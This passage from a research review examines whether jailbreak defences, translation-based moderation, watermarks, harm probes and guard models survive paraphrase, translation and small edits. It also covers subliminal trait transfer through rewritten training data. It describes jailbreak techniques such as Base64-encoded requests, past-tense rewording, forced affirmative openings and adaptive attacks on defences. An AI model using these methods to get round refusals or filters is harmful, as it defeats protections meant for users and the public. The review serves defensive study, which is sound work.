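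Robey and colleagues suggested replacing random edits with changes that preserve meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) did this by voting over paraphrases and similar rewrites, because character edits make the model's ordinary answers worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested both random edits and meaning-preserving changes against 100 jailbreaks, mainly from public sources, that used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. It also tested a method that masks 30 per cent of the tokens and asks the model to fill the gaps. The table gives success rates on six open models.

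| Model | No defence | Random edits (SmoothLLM) | Paraphrases | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

No method helped consistently, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that a defence can make a model less safe, which is plausible but less certain. The jailbreak success rate against Gemma rose from 0 to 5 per cent under a filter that only flags prompts and can't make a jailbreak more effective, so changes of a few points are probably noise. The 14-point rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM had a p-value of about 0.03, but it was one of 30 comparisons and the team did not correct for that. The clearest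 effect in the table is an improvement, with the success rate against Granite falling from 56 to 28 per cent under masking. Llama Guard 3 8B judged the answers, and its labels often flip when someone rewords an answer.

None of these jailbreaks targeted a particular defence, and a determined attacker would adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences of various kinds and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Paraphrasers are also vulnerable to tailored attacks. Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, output a ten-token attack string exactly. They needed full access to the paraphraser, so keeping it private should make such attacks harder.

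### Translating before screening

Translation can help with a different problem, a classifier that works well in English but poorly in other languages. The operator translates each message into English and screens the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested this on toxic and hateful posts in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUROC than the best available classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. That comparison left out classifiers trained on the same kind of posts as the test, and translation outperformed those in only three of seven languages.

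With the classifiers fixed, translation helped more in languages with plenty of training text and good translation systems, which limits its value in the languages where screening is often weakest. But when Llama 3.1 8B did the screening, translating first improved its accuracy in six of seven lower-resource languages.

A translation model can also refuse to translate. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some of the toxic posts, so the classifier received a refusal instead of a translation. Fine-tuning the model for translation reduced refusals in every language but improved the AUROC in only 11 of the 17.

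Screening a translation catches some harmful text that a model misses in the original, but the result depends on the translation. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label Urdu posts and their English translations as hateful, offensive or normal. Between 2.4 per cent (GPT-4o) and 9.9 per cent (Qwen2.5 7B) of posts received a harmful label in English but a normal one in Urdu. This measure treats the English label as correct, although a poor translation can make a harmless post sound offensive.

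Labels differed between the Urdu and English versions for 15.9 to 31.6 per cent of posts, so most of the changes were of other kinds, including harm that a model detected in Urdu but missed in English. Screening both versions would catch more harm but also produce more false alarms. On a sample of 125 posts, 12 to 15 per cent of labels changed with Google Translate and 19 to 25 per cent with a small version of the translation model NLLB.

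Developers can translate a guard's training data once instead of translating every message, but translation errors can teach the guard the wrong labels. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a check that translates each example back into English and keeps it only if its safety label is unchanged. However, the return translation can hide errors. In experiments for a Singaporean moderation system, *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports that adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples to Singlish training data lowered scores on all three Tamil tests, in one case from 50.9 to 23.1.

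### The price of rewriting every prompt

Any defence that rewrites every prompt also affects harmless users. Paraphrasing reduced Vicuna's and Alpaca's scores on ordinary instructions by about 10 per cent and Guanaco's by 15. Part of the loss may have come from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it. SmoothLLM, using 20 copies of each prompt with 5 per cent of the characters changed in each, lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

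SmoothLLM also multiplies the computation, because ten copies of a prompt require ten answers. Voting over paraphrases takes further computation to write the paraphrases. Training a guard model to score paraphrases consistently avoids this extra computation at run time, but has the risks described earlier.

Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. Their detectors, which looked for improbable text, caught nearly every GCG string but also flagged 6 to 9 per cent of harmless instructions on average. Rewording those prompts would be less disruptive than refusing them. But the detectors would miss most fluent jailbreaks, which look like ordinary text. It is less clear how rewriting affects wrongful refusals. Pratap and colleagues, for example, did not test harmless prompts.

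### Can rewording clean training data?

A model can acquire a trait from text that another model generated, even when the text is unrelated to the trait. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*, and earlier experiments demonstrated it with number sequences, code and mathematical reasoning. Rewording the data might remove the hidden signal, but Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the model doing the rewording can pass on a preference of its own.

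Researchers told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge model discarded any paraphrase it scored at 0.95 or below for faithfulness, and a filter discarded any that contained words connected with the animal. The researchers then trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and trained a control student on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference.

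When asked for its favourite animal, the student of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2 to 4 points for wolves, elephants and owls, and the owl result was not statistically significant.

The teacher's preference passed to the student even when the text contradicted it. Teachers that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. For eagles, the rise was 12.8 points. A second judge and a manual check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in at most 0.3 per cent of accepted paraphrases, which is probably too few to explain the increases.

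The result is somewhat less surprising because the teacher was instructed to "imbue" its answers with love for the animal. The teacher and student were also copies of the same model, and evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

The experiment tested a biased rewriter working on clean sentences, so it doesn't show whether an unbiased rewriter could clean text from a biased model. The experiments on codes in reasoning text suggest that strong paraphrasing would weaken signals in wording and formatting but not those in the choice of facts. Gisler and colleagues recommend tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The same advice applies to a model that rewrites data to clean it.

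A rewrite that removes an old watermark can also insert a new one. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* describes a way to watermark an existing document by splitting it into chunks and having a language model reword each one while adding a watermark. The method worked well on books and Wikipedia articles but poorly on computer code, where the rewrite has to keep the program working and the model therefore has fewer tokens to choose from. Larger models preserved the meaning better, while smaller ones allowed stronger watermarks. Earlier research found that training on watermarked text leaves detectable traces in a model, so a developer who cleans training data with someone else's rewriter may also pass that rewriter's watermark on to the model.

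## What decides whether a safety property survives?

No single explanation covers all five mechanisms. A watermark in the choice of words survives if enough of the original tokens do. For refusal, probes and guard models, survival depends more on whether the text resembles the training examples the mechanism learned to respond to, and on whether the model represents the language well enough to apply what it learned in English. The number of changed words doesn't predict either one well.

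### The results to explain

In the table, "survives" means little or no loss, and "weakens" means a clear loss that leaves the mechanism useful. "Fails" means the mechanism misses most cases or does little better than guessing. "Untested" means none of the experiments described so far measured it.

| Mechanism | Small edits | Paraphrase | Translation, high-resource language | Translation, low-resource language |
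|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in token choice | Survives | Weakens | Fails | Fails |
| Watermark tied to the meaning of each word (DEW) | Untested | Weakens | Weakens | Untested |
| Refusal, small open models and older commercial ones | Fails | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Refusal, recent commercial models | Untested | Untested | Survives | Survives |
| English-trained harm probe, everyday harmless prompts | Untested | Untested | Survives | Weakens |
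| English-trained harm probe, harmless lookalikes | Untested | Untested | Survives | Fails |
| Truth probe | Weakens | Untested | Weakens | Untested |
| Small guard models | Survives | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Large general-purpose models used as guards | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A model's use of its own written reasoning | Untested | Survives | Untested | Untested |

Some cells rest on narrow evidence. Refusal is marked "fails" under small edits because particular changes, such as an added space or phonetic spelling, can break it, though not every typo does. The low-resource-language result for commercial models comes mainly from Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. Commercial models generally had low failure rates in these tests, with Grok as an exception. The large guard models were tested on translations of the user's request only. Paraphrase counts as untested for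 truth probes because the one large experiment lacked a score for the original wording.

### Where is the signal?

A property should survive any change that preserves whatever carries it. A green-list watermark depends on the choice of tokens, while a message hidden in the choice of facts depends on the meaning of the text. A refusal depends on an internal score staying above a threshold.

Let m(x) be the meaning of a text x, and let T be a change that preserves meaning, so that m(T(x)) = m(x). If a mechanism's output f depends on meaning alone, we can write it as f(x) = F(m(x)), and then

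f(T(x)) = F(m(T(x))) = F(m(x)) = f(x)

The output is therefore the same after every faithful paraphrase or translation. The output of a function of tokens can change. For example, the number of green tokens in the museum sentence would match the number in its French translation only by chance.

Most real mechanisms respond to both meaning and wording. Denamganaï proposes splitting a score into two terms:

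s(x) = g(m(x)) + e(x), with |e(x)| ≤ ε

Here g is the response to meaning, e is the response to wording, and ε is the most that wording can add or subtract. Rewording can therefore move a score by at most 2ε, so it can't flip a verdict if the score is more than 2ε from the threshold. It also can't change the order of two texts if their meaning terms differ by more than 2ε.

Suppose ε is 0.5, and the meaning terms are 4 for a harmful request, 3.2 for a harmless lookalike and 0 for a recipe. The harmful request scores above the recipe in any wording. But wording can lower the harmful request to 3.5 and raise the lookalike to 3.7, which reverses their order. The harm probes show this pattern. In languages where they confuse harmful requests with harmless lookalikes, they still separate blatant harm from everyday requests.

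However, any bounded score fits the formula if we let g be the midpoint of the scores for all wordings of the same meaning, so the formula is informative only when ε is small. Typical rewordings can make ε look smaller than it is, because ε has to cover unusual rewordings too. In Denamganaï's experiment, the median rewrite hardly moved the reconstructed activations, but 5 per cent of rewrites moved them more than a quarter as far as a description of another conversation did. Shuffling the words of a description moved them 15.2 per cent as far. Denamganaï interprets this as sensitivity to word order, but shuffling also damages the meaning, so we can't attribute all of the movement to e.

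The best evidence for this explanation comes from Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries, because the team decided in advance where to put each signal. Strong paraphrasing hardly affected signals encoded in the choice of facts but greatly weakened those encoded in wording and formatting. Attacks show the same pattern. Rewriting a prompt disables attacks that use nonsense strings much more reliably than attacks phrased as natural-sounding questions.

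The watermark ATW is the hardest case for this explanation. Its designers tied the signal to the meaning of the preceding text, but the watermark barely survived translation, though it survived paraphrase well. So we can't tell from a mechanism's design where its signal is. We have to test it, which leaves little for the explanation to predict.

### What did safety training cover?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that refusals often fail because of *mismatched generalization*. A model first learns from a large and varied collection of text, then from a much smaller set of safety examples, so it has abilities that safety training did not cover. If a request uses one of these abilities, the model can follow it but has not learned to refuse it.

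Their clearest example uses Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question was encoded in Base64. GPT-4 also produced harmful answers to encoded requests. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, though doing both worked best. Wei and colleagues think the models learned Base64 in pretraining and that safety training included no inputs that unnatural. They also apply this explanation to attacks that don't hide the request, including asking for unusual output formats and giving long runs of unrelated instructions.

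The explanation divides text into three regions:

- The model can follow the text, and safety training carries over to it. The model refuses.
- The model can follow the text, but safety training does not carry over. The model gives a harmful answer.
- The model can't follow the text. Its answer is confused or irrelevant.

Translating a request into a rare language can therefore make a weak model less harmful and a stronger one more harmful. The small models that Nawal and colleagues studied fit this pattern. In low-resource languages, they gave harmful answers slightly more often when they understood the request and less often when they didn't.

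Training experiments are stronger evidence because they change the coverage directly. GPT-3.5 learned to refuse past-tense requests after seeing examples of them. Karne's guard caught far more indirect harmful requests after training on varied wordings, with few extra false alarms. If the failures had occurred because the wordings were inherently hard to judge, a modest amount of extra data should not have helped so much.

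Coverage also matters for probes. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. Within any one kind of conversation, probes for all three concepts learned quickly, making half of their eventual improvement after a median of 7 to 11 generated examples. The concepts differed in how well probes trained on one kind of conversation worked on other kinds. When those other conversations were generated, the AUROC was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. When they were real, it was 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

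The kinds of example in this experiment were situations, such as medical notes or a contradicted source document, not languages or rewordings. The experiment still suggests why McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe worked so well across languages. For some concepts, a probe needs few kinds of example because it can learn most of what it needs for the rest from one kind.

Grok's results fit this explanation worst. Safety training presumably covers English best, yet Grok was less safe in English than in Bengali. Reasoning shrank the gap but didn't reverse it. In the eight configurations that used reasoning, Grok responded unsafely to 10.0 per cent of English prompts and 6.8 per cent of Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 prompts and responses from configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in low-resource languages,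 whereas uneven training coverage should produce the opposite pattern.

Wei and colleagues' other failure mode, *competing objectives*, might explain this. It occurs when a model's training to be helpful or to continue a text smoothly conflicts with its training to be safe. A request to begin with "Absolutely! Here's" exploits the conflict, because a refusal rarely follows those words. If Grok's training in following instructions is strongest in English, helpfulness may override safety more often in English, though nobody has tested this.

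Another weakness of this explanation is that developers rarely publish their safety data. After any failure, we can say that training didn't cover the text, and usually no one outside the company can check. The training experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the many jailbreaks that the explanation fits in hindsight.

### Is unfamiliar text enough to explain the failures?

Mismatched generalization concerns the gap between two sets of training data. A simpler hypothesis is that a model gets worse at everything as text becomes less like what it has seen. If u measures how unfamiliar the text is, the damage should depend only on u. A typo and a translation with the same u should then do equal harm, regardless of how many words each changes.

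Haller and colleagues found something close to this for truth probes. Typos, stray punctuation and odd word order all lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. The team reached the same conclusions when they measured familiarity by how often the statements' word sequences appeared in a model's public training data.

Translation into French and Spanish did not fit this pattern, but perplexity is hard to compare between languages. A comparison within English is stronger evidence against the pattern, because the subject that was better represented in the training data was not more robust. When Haller and colleagues altered the questions, the probe held up well on electrical engineering, where perplexity was relatively high to begin with, but its performance fell sharply on US history, where perplexity had been lower.

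For refusal, the past-tense questions are the strongest evidence against the idea that safety fails on inputs far from the training data. They are written in ordinary English, yet they led GPT-4o to answer most of the harmful requests that it refused when asked directly. Such questions are familiar from pretraining but were probably rare in safety training. We can keep the idea if we measure distance only from the safety examples, but it then becomes a version of mismatched generalization.

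Zhang and colleagues make a different argument against unfamiliarity as the explanation. They treat it as a property of the prompt, which should affect all models alike and so can't explain why Grok and GPT show opposite patterns. This isn't quite right, because developers train on different text and a Bengali prompt may be more familiar to one model than to another. But English is very unlikely to be less familiar than Bengali to any of these models, so the conclusion probably holds.

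### What do languages share inside a model?

Many studies suggest that a model converts text into representations of concepts that are partly shared across languages, works on those, and then converts the result into the output language. The evidence is strongly against a model learning each language separately, which would mean that safety training in English did nothing for French.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, tested this by moving activations between translation prompts in EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

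1. Ask the model to translate "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian.
2. Record the activations at the last token of the word, and average them over the language pairs.
3. Ask the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French.
4. Replace the activations at that word with the average for "mill".

If the model produces "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must have carried the concept without fixing the language, because language-specific activations could not change the concept and leave the output in French. For most language pairs, the model produced the new concept at least as accurately as when asked to translate that word normally. The effect appeared early in training.

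Some of the apparent improvement came from correcting copying mistakes rather than from better translation. Without inserted activations, the model sometimes copied the French word "coin" into English instead of translating it as "corner", and inserting activations can correct that kind of mistake. This doesn't undermine the main finding, because even correcting the mistake requires the concept to carry over between languages.

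Task representations also seem to carry over between languages. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) studied function vectors, which are activations that lead a model to perform a particular task. Vectors extracted from English translation into one language also promoted correct translations from English into other languages.

How well a language connects to the shared space depends partly on how much of it is in the model's training data. English made up between a third and a half of EuroLLM's training data, and Estonian and Finnish about 1 per cent each. The model largely failed to translate words to or from Swahili and Welsh, which were not in the data. Cantonese was missing too, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it is similar to Mandarin. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) likewise found that related languages often represent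 concepts in similar directions, even when the training data contains comparatively little of one of them.

However, the shared space depends on which languages the model learned. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 40 small models, including bilingual ones that learned English alongside one of eight other languages. The second language changed how the model represented English concepts such as "wedding dress", and different languages could shift the same concept in opposite directions. Two languages can therefore share most of a concept but differ in its finer associations.

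All this predicts that a signal learned in English should carry over to other high-resource languages, and it does. Balani and Panda's English probe separated harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes almost perfectly in French and Spanish. The signal should be weaker in low-resource languages and lose fine distinctions first, though related languages with more training data should help somewhat.

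Ivanova's results suggest that sharing tokens with a related language may help. Qwen answered far fewer harmful requests in Belarusian, which shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with Russian, than in Bashkir or Tajik. Tajik is a form of Persian, but it is written in Cyrillic while Persian uses the Arabic alphabet, so the two share few tokens. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), summarizing earlier research, lists token overlap, similarity and the amount of training among the factors that affect how well languages align. A comparison of three languages on one model can't separate the effects of these factors.

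To look for the harm signal itself, Ifebi and colleagues trained separate probes in each of their 18 languages to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with the same structure. The AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in the first three resource tiers, but it approached chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers. Because each language had its own probes, a change in the form of the signal can't easily explain the loss. In the other languages, though, the test is easier than it sounds because a probe could use tone. For example, one harmless request replaced "inciting violence or harm" with "encouraging peace and support".

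The measured angle between each language's harm representation and the English one was 40 to 65 degrees in high-resource languages and about 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest-resource tier, where 90 degrees means no alignment. Noise probably inflates all of these angles, because 770 prompts per language are too few to estimate a direction precisely in roughly 4,000 dimensions, so the trend across tiers is more informative than the angles themselves.

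### Do training data and tokenizers decide the outcome?

Shared representations may be the mechanism behind the resource explanation. A language with little training text connects poorly to the concepts that the model learned in English. A tokenizer built mainly for other languages makes this worse by splitting words into fragments that the model has to reassemble. Both problems should weaken any safety mechanism that depends on the model understanding the language.

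The broad trend is clear, both in the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured and in Balani and Panda's probe scores on lookalikes.

How much of this comes from tokenizers is much less clear. When Balani and Panda controlled for the number of tokens per word as well as translation quality, the correlation between resource tier and the probe's loss fell from about 0.7 to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya. Splitting words into more tokens could therefore account for about half of the tier effect, though nine languages are too few to be confident.

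Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much translation lengthened a prompt in tokens and the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. This is evidence against fragmentation explaining why some prompts are harder than others within a language, but not against it explaining why some languages are harder than others. Their formula assigns any difficulty shared by all Swahili prompts to a separate term for Swahili, so a tokenizer that handles the whole language badly would not affect the correlation. Another limitation is that they counted tokens with one tokenizer library for all five model families.

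Their 22 configurations that were least safe in English challenge the resource explanation more than any of these details. No model has more training text in Bengali than in English, and no common tokenizer splits English into smaller pieces than Bengali. Resources may limit how well a model can recognize harm, but developers' choices about when to refuse can matter more.

The explanation also accounts for little of how token-based watermarks behave. Their green-list signal is already very weak after translation into high-resource languages. The detector just counts tokens, so a model's skill in the language matters only indirectly.

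### Why can a small edit do more damage than translation?

Mismatched generalization best explains most of these cases. The open models that answered harmful requests after a single added space had learned what text usually follows such a space, but had not learned to refuse after one. French requests differ far more from the English originals, yet safety training carries over to them through representations that the two languages share.

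The other explanations fit this case less well. The space doesn't change the language or its resources, and it leaves almost all of the text as familiar as before, so a measure of average unfamiliarity would predict little damage. Phonetic misspellings such as "diskrimineshun" fit the same account.

Aya's high compliance with code-switched requests is a less certain example, because it may have misread some of them.

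Another group of small edits disables attack strings, and the location of the signal explains why. Whether an edit changes the part of the string that makes the attack succeed matters more than the size of the edit.

### Does size matter once familiarity is known?

The size of a perturbation strongly affects whether a token-based watermark survives, if we measure size by the share of token sequences left intact, while the perturbation's familiarity has no effect.

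For guard models, Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment comes closest to separating the effects of perturbation size and familiarity. ShieldAgent changed nearly twice as many verdicts in Amharic as in French, and size can't explain that gap because both translations replace nearly every word. It also changed more verdicts after English rewording than after typos. Size may explain this difference, but rewording can also make a request less similar to phrases in the guard's training data.

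The truth probe results are consistent with this within English, where perplexity accounted for most of the difference between kinds of edit. The extra damage from translation could be a real effect of the size of the change, or perplexity could have understated how unfamiliar the translated text was.

The size of a change seems to predict little about whether refusal, probes or guards still work beyond what familiarity explains, but none of these experiments analyzed the two measures together. OLMo would be a good model for doing so because its developers publish both its safety training examples and its pretraining text. Researchers could alter a set of harmful requests in many ways and record the share of tokens left unchanged in each version and the version's similarity to the nearest safety examples. If the share of unchanged tokens no longer predicted refusal among versions with equal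 similarity, the size of a change would matter only because larger changes tend to produce less familiar text.
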